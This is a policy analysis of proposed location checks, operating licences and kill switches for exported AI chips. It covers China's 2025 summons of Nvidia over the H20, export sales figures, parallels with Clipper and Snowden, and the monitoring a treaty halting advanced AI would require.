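American companies warned in the 1990s that foreign buyers would refuse products if the US government held a key to them, but nobody measured whether the companies were right. The closest thing to a test for AI chips began in China in July 2025, although nobody has publicly shown that the chip involved contained a location check or a kill switch.

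### The H20 summons

The H20 was a data-centre chip that Nvidia had weakened to stay within US export limits so that it could sell it in China. The Trump administration blocked it anyway in April 2025, then lifted the block in July. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that about two weeks later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20 and hand over supporting documents.

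The regulator gave two grounds for the summons, according to Xinhua's English-language report *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). It said that some American lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry tracking functions, and that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had disclosed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

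The first ground was true, since Huizenga had introduced the Chip Security Act in May and the White House's AI Action Plan had recommended exploring location checks a week before the summons. The second was true only of tracking. A firmware update could probably add location checks, but nobody had shown that Nvidia could switch off a chip it had already sold.

Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". Read literally, this denial covers remote shutdown but not location tracking. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia released that December, could locate a GPU but not disable it. The software was therefore consistent with both Nvidia's denial and the regulator's belief that tracking was feasible.

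Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains that the main threat to Nvidia was a formal cybersecurity review. The summons itself was not a penalty under Chinese law, and any fines that followed would have been trivial for Nvidia, at up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). The American memory maker Micron failed a cybersecurity review in May 2023. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove its products, and many other Chinese companies became wary of buying them.

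### Sales in China, 2025 to 2026

| Nvidia's quarter ending | Export-controlled chips sold to China | State of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $4.6 billion of H20s, with another $2.5 billion undelivered | Washington blocked the H20 in April |
| July 2025 | No H20s | Washington lifted the block in July |
| October 2025 | About $50 million of H20s | Washington issued some licences; Beijing discouraged purchases |
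| July 2026 | Near zero | Washington allowed the stronger H200; Beijing held back approval |
| October 2026 | $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips | Beijing let in limited numbers |

In the weeks around the summons, Chinese authorities sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20. The guidance was strongest for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). By late August some Chinese customers had American licences, but Nvidia had shipped nothing under them (*Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, 2025; Nvidia's financial year runs ahead of the calendar). Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said H20 sales could still reach $5 billion that quarter if geopolitical issues eased.

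They came to about one per cent of that. In Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress said large orders "never materialized" and blamed geopolitics and a more competitive Chinese market.

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much faster chip. A January rule capped shipments at half the volume sold to American customers for domestic use and required independent testing in the United States. By May the Commerce Department had cleared sales to more than ten Chinese companies, but Beijing had not formally approved imports (MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026)).

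By November 2026, around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, while several of China's largest internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000, according to Reuters figures cited in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia then stopped shipping the licensed chips, which Kress, its interim chief executive, announced on 17 November without giving a reason. Sales of the chips in the previous quarter were $2.4 billion, about 2 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Jacob Feldgoise, of the CSET study on tracking chips, told TechCrunch that China had largely refused deliveries before Nvidia ended them.

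### What fear of backdoors can explain

Washington's block on H20 shipments caused the first part of the fall, which had nothing to do with backdoors. The block stopped $2.5 billion of shipments in the quarter to April 2025, according to a summary of Nvidia's results on the financial site Alpha Spread. Nvidia sold no H20s to China in the next quarter, which ended four days before the summons.

Fear better explains the autumn of 2025, when licences existed but the orders did not come. On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security had publicly warned that foreign chips might contain backdoors and suggested that people in sensitive posts use domestic ones. The notices that followed were strictest about government and security work, where anyone who feared remote shutdown would start.

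But Beijing had other reasons to be wary of the H20. Two members of Trump's cabinet had described it as a fourth-rate product that would help to hold back Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, and Geopolitechs reports that Chinese scepticism about the chip then rose sharply. The terms of sale were also unsettled on the American side, since Nvidia had agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from the chip in China. And Beijing had shut out Micron, another American chipmaker, on security grounds two years before anyone in Congress proposed tracking.

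The behaviour of Chinese companies is also evidence against fear of a kill switch as the main cause. They bought H200s when Beijing let them, rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia and paid smugglers for more. Smuggled chips would be the first targets of any kill switch, so the companies that bought them cannot have been very worried about one. By 2026, reports described Beijing's import limits as an effort to promote domestic processors.

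This evidence doesn't prove that the summons was a pretext. Officials can want to protect Huawei and also worry about sabotage, and sales figures can't separate the two motives. The affair shows that a bill still waiting for its first committee vote was enough to give a foreign regulator grounds for an accusation. We can learn much less from it about the buyers the Chip Security Act would mostly affect, who are in countries where American companies may legally sell their best chips.

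### Buyers in other countries

In *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the think tank CSIS (the Center for Strategic and International Studies) makes the fullest case that the Act would reduce foreign buyers' trust. It argues that the more people associate American chips with built-in enforcement, the more easily rivals can market themselves as neutral. It expects governments and companies in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe to look for alternatives, and recommends rewarding customers who volunteer for checks instead of making checks mandatory.

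CSIS supports this with two parallels, neither very strong. The first is Clipper, which it says caused commercial losses for American technology companies and led to foreign competitors. But the losses that companies reported in the 1990s came mainly from export limits on key length, and hardly anyone abroad was offered a Clipper telephone. The second is the F-35 fighter, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidered, partly because they feared American control through its software. Switzerland's dispute was mostly about price, though, and it kept its order while planning to buy fewer aircraft.

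Purchases so far suggest that foreign buyers would accept such controls. In November 2025, four months after the H20 summons, Amazon's cloud business and the Saudi state-backed company HUMAIN announced plans to deploy up to 150,000 AI accelerators. The Commerce Department approved exports to HUMAIN and to G42, an Emirati company, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements, and both accepted. Malaysia added its own control in July 2025, when its trade ministry began requiring permits to re-export American AI chips. In Europe, Deutsche Telekom and the French AI developer Mistral announced large Nvidia purchases a month after the Act's introduction.

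None of these buyers had to accept a location check, so the best direct evidence comes from Nvidia's tracking programme. Cloud companies in Southeast Asia must now join Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners, who get preferred access to scarce chips (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). This resembles the incentive that CSIS proposed. But many existing users may have installed the software just to manage their hardware, and Nvidia has not said how many companies turned it down. Nvidia also has not disclosed any penalty for refusing the version it made compulsory for foreign AI cloud companies (TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

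Nvidia's sales to customers with headquarters outside the United States were roughly level, at about $18 billion, in the quarters to April 2025 and April 2026. The 2025 sales included H20 chips sold to China. Nvidia reported that these customers' share of its revenue fell from 42 to 22 per cent, but the fall reflects growth in American purchases rather than a foreign retreat. American companies bought so much more that total revenue rose from about $44 billion to $82 billion, and some of the chips they bought went into data centres abroad.

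### More exports in exchange for tracking

Supporters of the Act think tracking would win foreign customers. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, the Commerce Department pushes countries towards Chinese chips if it restricts exports broadly, and helps smugglers if it approves them freely. Location checks would let the department approve more sales without losing track of the chips.

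The Gulf approvals fit this argument, since Washington allowed more sales once buyers accepted conditions. US policy toward China does not, because Trump opened the Chinese market to the H200 without any location check. Tracking did not protect Southeast Asia's supply either. In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced limits on advanced chips for countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, The Standard reported. The department was concerned about Chinese companies renting chips remotely, which a location check cannot detect. A Malaysian cloud company could therefore install the tracking software, pass every check and still lose its supply.

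### The losses after Snowden

Foreign buyers faced a similar concern in 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures showed that American technology might serve American intelligence. One leaked programme, PRISM, collected data from large US internet companies. That August the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, forecast that American cloud companies would lose between $21.5 billion and $35 billion over three years, assuming they lost 10 or 20 per cent of their foreign market. An analyst at the research firm Forrester thought the damage to the whole industry could reach $180 billion.

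Later estimates disagreed. In 2015 Forrester estimated from a survey of buyers that the loss in cloud services between 2014 and 2016 would be only about $500 million, because many customers had encrypted their own data instead of leaving. The foundation said the same year that the total would probably far exceed $35 billion, but it cited examples of lost business and made no new calculation. Nobody can measure the loss directly, because that would require knowing what American companies would have sold without the leaks.

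There is little sign in the market of a mass departure from American cloud providers. Amazon's cloud revenue roughly quadrupled between 2013 and 2016. European providers were the most likely to benefit from distrust of American ones, but their share of the European market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022, according to Synergy Research Group.

Governments reacted more strongly than companies did. Brazil chose Swedish fighter jets over Boeing's in December 2013, and officials told Reuters that US spying had hurt Boeing, although the Swedish aircraft was also cheaper. China's central government had 60 products from the network equipment maker Cisco on its approved purchasing list in 2012 and none by late 2014. Local products filled the list, so protectionism may have mattered as much as espionage, as it may have in China's response to Nvidia's H20 chip.

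Controls on AI chips could worry foreign buyers less than PRISM did in some ways and more in others. PRISM was secret and gave access to people's data, while a location check would be public and reveal only roughly where a chip was. But a cloud customer in 2014 could respond by encrypting files, while a customer who fears a kill switch could avoid it only by buying a different chip.

### The supply of substitutes

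In the 1990s, foreign buyers could easily find alternatives to Clipper, because foreign companies already sold hundreds of encryption products and any competent programmer could write another from a published cipher. An AI accelerator is harder to replace because it needs an advanced factory, fast memory and software that developers know how to use.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips a year, against estimated Chinese demand for 1.8 million H20s. Those figures date from 2025 and count different chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C was rated at about five times as many operations a second as an H20, so 200,000 of them would have replaced roughly a million H20s, a little over half of the demand. The share may have been lower, because the H20 had faster memory, which matters for running trained models.

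Huawei's plans would have more than closed that gap. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that the company intended to make about 600,000 of the 910C in 2026, equal to about 3 million H20s by the same conversion. That helps explain why Beijing could refuse a weakened chip. China gave up more computing power by refusing the H200. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong could together do about a quarter more operations a second than all the 910Cs Huawei planned to make that year.

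CSIS also cites allegations that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. Each 910C processor combines two of these chips, so the stock could have supplied about a million processors. Once it ran out, Chinese factories would have to make the replacements.

Huawei can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of its 910C chips, and the research firm SemiAnalysis calculated in 2025 that the system outperformed Nvidia's comparable 72-chip system while using nearly four times the power. That trade may suit China, which has plenty of electricity and a government willing to pay for independence. It is less attractive to a commercial cloud company in Europe or the Gulf whose customers already write their software for Nvidia's chips.

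Such a company would also struggle to get the chips. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei was offering buyers in the Gulf and Thailand only a few thousand of an older model. That May, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project using 3,000 Huawei processors, and her office withdrew the statement a day later. The US Commerce Department had just warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world might break American export rules.

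The other large suppliers, including AMD and Google, are American, and the Act would cover their exported chips as well as Nvidia's. CSIS suggests that chipmakers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could benefit from distrust of American chips, but none of them yet sells a rival to Nvidia's best training chips in large numbers. Nvidia also has more orders than it can fill. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rules on foreign data centres could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Kress answered that other customers were waiting to buy the same chips.

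## Could the controls be turned against the owners of the chips?

Buyers who distrust built-in controls fear that an outsider, such as a criminal or a hostile spy service, could take over the mechanism, or that the government or company running it could use it for something other than stopping smugglers. Better security would help against outsiders, but it would not restrain people who hold the keys lawfully. The worst harm either group could cause depends on what the mechanism can do.

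| Mechanism | If an outsider gains control | If the operator misuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | A spy service obtains a map of data centres and their users | Officials watch lawful customers |
| Operating licence | Chips in many countries stop working | A government shuts down the chips of a rival or critic |
| Usage reports | Competitors learn about confidential work | Officials monitor what companies compute |

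### Location records

The CAIS Action Fund argues that location checks are not surveillance because a ping would place a chip only within about 50 miles, companies would keep the data, and operators already collect power and temperature readings that are more revealing.

This is a good defence of the ping itself, which may be even less precise than the Fund suggests. A signal in fibre travels fifty miles (about 80 km) and back in 0.8 milliseconds, so a single server could locate a chip to within that distance only if the server was nearby and the chip answered almost at once.

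The defence is weaker for the records that would build up. Under the Chip Security Act, Commerce could keep a register of chips and their users, and anyone who stole it would have a list of targets for espionage or sabotage. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), intelligence services can probably already locate sites with as few as 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Satellites can see the power lines and heat of such sites. The register would add most about smaller sites and about users, whom satellites cannot identify. The Salt Typhoon hackers copied information about court-ordered surveillance from American telephone companies, so a spy service would probably want to steal a chip register too.

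An attacker could also cause trouble for an honest owner without stealing anything. Congesting a data centre's network could slow its chips' replies until the check could no longer rule out that they were in China. Under the version of the Act that the House committee approved in March 2026, the exporter might then have to report the failure to the government. An audit could clear the owner, so this is more a nuisance than a serious danger.

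### Mass shutdown

An operating licence is riskier because the chip stops if nobody renews it. Nvidia argues that kill switches create "single points of failure", where one breach can disable a whole system. Its 2025 post lists medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems among the equipment that contains its processors. Most proposals cover only data-centre chips, so they would not affect much of that equipment. But a hospital that runs its software in a data centre could still lose service.

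CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a primer for policymakers, supports research on offline licences, which expire after a set time or are used up as the chip runs. It says that these licences do not imply the power to shut down a chip at will, and that such a power would be undesirable.

How much protection this gives depends on the length of the licence. Suppose every chip has a 90-day licence and the expiry dates are spread evenly. If an attacker disabled the issuer, about 1.1 per cent of the chips would stop each day, or 11 per cent in ten days, so the issuer would have some time to recover. With one-day licences, every chip would stop within a day. A 90-day licence also helps smugglers, however, because a chip stolen at a random moment would keep working for 45 days on average. If the licence ran out with use instead, the busiest chips would stop first.

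Offline licensing therefore protects owners better against a sudden attack than against a government that can wait for licences to expire. An official could not stop a customer's chips immediately, but could stop them later by refusing to renew their licences.

### Confidential work

Usage reports could reveal what a company is doing with its chips. CNAS describes meters that would record elapsed time, arithmetic operations, power use and transfers to memory, so that software could work out what kind of job the chip was running. A regulator who received these raw measurements could learn when a company was training a model and roughly how large the model was, but would learn little from only a signed statement that no large training run had taken place.

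The safest arrangement would therefore process the measurements inside the chip and send out only the answer. This relies on the trusted execution environment, the protected area of the processor. CNAS warns that the version in the H100 cannot withstand an attacker with physical access, such as a dishonest employee at the data centre. O'Gara and colleagues list leaks of owners' intellectual property among the problems that still need research.

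Some of this exposure already exists. A dishonest employee can attack a chip whether or not it produces usage reports, and cloud companies can observe their customers' power use. A mandate would add regular reports to someone outside the business, who could ask for more detail later.

### The keys that chip makers already hold

Buyers already have to trust the chip maker heavily. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips check that their firmware is genuine, and the company certifies each chip's identity. An intruder who stole the firmware signing key could write a version that slowed the chips down, disabled them or spied on their users. A government could do the same by forcing Nvidia to sign such firmware.

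Chip makers already use this kind of control to restrict their own customers. Nvidia limited how fast some of its graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency so that enough cards would be left for gamers, according to *New funding round on hardware enabled mechanisms*. Some firms can also remotely deactivate certain features on their chips, CNAS reports.

Hackers also broke into Nvidia in February 2022, demanded that it remove the mining limit and leaked some of its data, including two expired code-signing certificates. Other criminals used the certificates to make malware look like genuine Nvidia software for Windows. The theft shows that attackers can reach valuable secrets inside the company, although these were not the keys that protect the chips' firmware.

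Nvidia is therefore a single point of failure for its customers. Its argument against adding another is still reasonable, because firmware signing protects owners against malicious firmware from anyone but Nvidia, while a licence server does not benefit owners who obey the law. But a location check that used the existing keys would give a thief who had them little additional power.

### What a mandate would add

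Owners can now refuse a firmware update, or try it on a few machines first, so malicious firmware would probably spread slowly. Operating licences would make owners install security fixes, which CNAS counts as an advantage. But if a chip will not run without the latest firmware, its owner cannot refuse a malicious update. This may be the largest new risk from outsiders, since a stolen signing key would become much more useful to an attacker. A grace period for updates would reduce the risk, but it would also leave known flaws open for longer.

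Scher and colleagues suggest bundling location tracking with essential security patches to encourage owners to install it. An owner who objected to tracking would then have to leave known flaws unrepaired. That would be a bad choice to force on honest customers, and some might stop installing patches.

A licensing mandate would also make it easier for a government to stop a particular customer from running its AI chips. Today officials would have to persuade or compel Nvidia to write disabling firmware and get the customer to install it. If chips needed operating licences, officials could tell the issuer not to renew that customer's. The location checks in the Chip Security Act add much less of this risk, because a chip that fails a check keeps running.

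### From exports to use

The Act does not include operating licences, but people who expect the controls to grow have some evidence. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department asked in October 2023 for technical ways to limit the training of large AI models and said that chips containing them might be exempt from some export controls. The primer recommends starting with location checks, and says the same scheme could later include operating licences and limits on how many chips can work together. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the committee's version would have Commerce study safeguards against "misuse" as well as theft and unauthorised transfer.

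The government has begun to regulate how chips are used after export. Under a Commerce rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, shipments to some foreign data centres need a licence if the centres supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in countries such as China. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports* that an operator may also need a licence to start supplying such a company from chips already on its site, so it could break the rule without shipping anything.

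The House has also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce require licenses for remote use of controlled chips if it found a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. "Foreign policy" is a broad ground, and a future administration might try to use it in a trade dispute. Nvidia said in November that it supported legislation to give the remote-access rules explicit authority, according to CBS News.

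These extensions close a gap in location checks, which cannot show who is renting a chip. In 1993, the FBI wanted to ban encryption without escrow to close a similar gap in Clipper. In both cases, closing the gap required power over more people.

The next extension could be Foster's plan for operating licences. The licences Commerce issues now are legal documents, and an operator who ignores the rules can keep using the chips until someone catches the violation. With a digital licence, the government could enforce the same rules by stopping the chips from running.

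This progression is not inevitable. Lawmakers moved the Chip Security Act away from kill switches as they revised it, and the November rule served the original aim of keeping computing power from China. So far, the evidence shows the government using more methods for that aim, not using controls on AI chips for a different one.

### Monitoring under a halt to advanced AI

An international halt to advanced AI would be a different purpose for the controls, and it would apply to American as well as foreign owners. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft of such an agreement. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote a much more detailed one for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligent AI, far more capable than humans, could cause human extinction. Under their plan, the United States and China would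 lead a coalition that stopped anyone from building it until researchers could do so safely. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt the plan.

The draft would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and developers would have to give the coalition supervised access to their training code and data. Smaller runs would need no permission.

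To enforce these limits, governments would monitor every group of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. A smaller group would therefore be too slow for a prohibited training run unless its owner was willing to wait a long time.

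The threshold would exempt almost all individuals, but it would cover many organisations. Three standard servers in the same building, each with eight H100s, would exceed it, so it could cover a university laboratory or a small company. As chips improve, it would cover smaller installations. A single Nvidia server with eight of the newer B200 chips would exceed it, because those chips have about 1,440 GB of memory in total, compared with 1,280 GB for 16 H100s.

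Owners above the threshold would have to house their chips in declared facilities. If governments moved a small cluster, its owner could keep ownership and use it remotely. Each country would send the coalition's technical body a register of its chips within 120 days and update it every 90 days. Owners would need the coalition's approval to transfer a chip. Monitoring could include inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and features that let the coalition's Executive Council disable chips remotely. If the coalition could not verify what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off.

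Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms to make such a threshold obsolete. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year, two after two years and 0.6 after three, when it would begin to cover individual chips. They write that monitoring consumers' computers is "certainly not morally desirable", and propose restricting AI research instead. That would shift some monitoring from machines to people. Governments could interview researchers, track where former AI researchers worked and place auditors inside some organisations.

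The draft's precedents for restricting research include the arms-export rules that the United States applied to encryption until 1996. The draft presents these precedents as evidence of what governments can do, not as proof that such restrictions would work. Encryption is a discouraging example, since foreign suppliers were selling hundreds of products by the time the rules loosened.

They accept that centralised chips, monitored training and tracking of researchers could help an authoritarian government, but argue that the alternative is worse, because a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight and leave one to ten people in control of it. They suggest multilateral control, narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards, and note that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, including of Americans.

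The comparison is persuasive only to someone who expects superintelligence soon. If it is decades away, the monitoring would restrict people now in return for protection they might not need for a long time. Existing surveillance is also weak evidence that more would be safe. The draft includes some practical safeguards, such as logs of who has seen training data and a ban on inspectors taking it away, but it leaves each country to set most of the limits on its own police and intelligence agencies.

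Smaller countries would have particular reason to worry. The Executive Council would at first consist only of the United States and China, and both would have to agree before it took any new action. Neither could then disable a third country's chips alone, but the two could do it together. Other members could recommend changes to the agreement but not adopt them. The agreement would have no end date, although members would meet every three years to review it.

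### Safeguards against Clipper's faults

Many of Clipper's faults suggest safeguards for AI chips. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act partly includes some of these safeguards, though lawmakers may have changed it since.

| Fault in Clipper | Safeguard | June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Secret cipher | Published design | Left to Commerce |
| Review by invited experts | Independent testing | Commerce must study vulnerabilities |
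| One key opened every call a chip had made | Minimal data | Pings reveal little, but Commerce may keep a register |
| Both escrow agencies in the executive branch | Divided authority | Exporters run the checks, but Commerce may make its own |
| Users did not learn of a key's release | Notice to owners | Left to Commerce |
| Officials could change the rules | Limits in law | No duty to require a kill switch, but no ban on one |
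| Unit key never expired | Expiry dates | No apparent end date for the main requirement |

Publishing the design should be easier than it was with Clipper, whose escrow depended on a secret cipher. A location check depends instead on each chip's secret key and the speed of light for its security. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) also proposes open-source designs for flexHEG, though buyers would still need a way to test sample chips.

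Clipper's history strongly supports independent testing, because Blaze, who demonstrated the flaw in the LEAF, was an outsider free to publish. CNAS similarly suggests that the US cybersecurity agency consider paying researchers who find flaws and hiring teams to attack the chips. A yearly study by Commerce would be useful, but it would not give outsiders the same freedom to publish findings that embarrass the government.

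Dividing authority is harder with a licence than with a key. Clipper's two agencies both had to cooperate before anyone could read a call, which protected the user. If two issuers both have to approve a licence, either of them can stop the chip by refusing. CNAS suggests that several parties might have to agree to create a licence, but the effect depends on how many must agree. If a chip needs approval from k of n issuers, it takes n − k + 1 refusals to stop it and k dishonest issuers to license a smuggled chip.

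| Issuers | Approvals needed | Refusals that stop the chip | Dishonest issuers needed to license a smuggled chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The arrangement with three issuers is therefore safer for owners than the one with two, and no worse at stopping smugglers. Scher and colleagues mention that the United States and China could install mutual kill switches, so that either could permanently shut down the other's large clusters if the other left the agreement. Their draft does not adopt this option, which would make owners less safe because every owner's chips would depend on relations between the two governments.

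Notifying owners is easier for location checks than for wiretaps, which depend on secrecy. Commerce could tell an owner whenever it looked up the owner's records, and delay the notice if it suspected smuggling. Congress could also require Commerce to delete old records, forbid it to share them for unrelated investigations, and make the location-check requirement expire unless renewed. These rules need no new technology and would protect owners better than the June text's kill-switch clause.

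The technical safeguards are less certain. O'Gara and colleagues say that chips still need better protection against physical attacks, possibly including attacks by governments. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on such mechanisms since CNAS's January 2024 estimate. Nobody has yet shown that a licensing system with several issuers can run reliably across millions of AI chips, or that a usage report can satisfy a suspicious government without exposing the owner's work.

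Better tamper resistance would make it harder for thieves to extract keys and for smugglers to evade a check, but it would also stop an honest owner from removing a control that a government had begun to abuse. Clipper's users could get around key escrow with Blaze's method, at least for e-mail and files, but owners of a chip that nobody could tamper with would have to rely on the law for protection.
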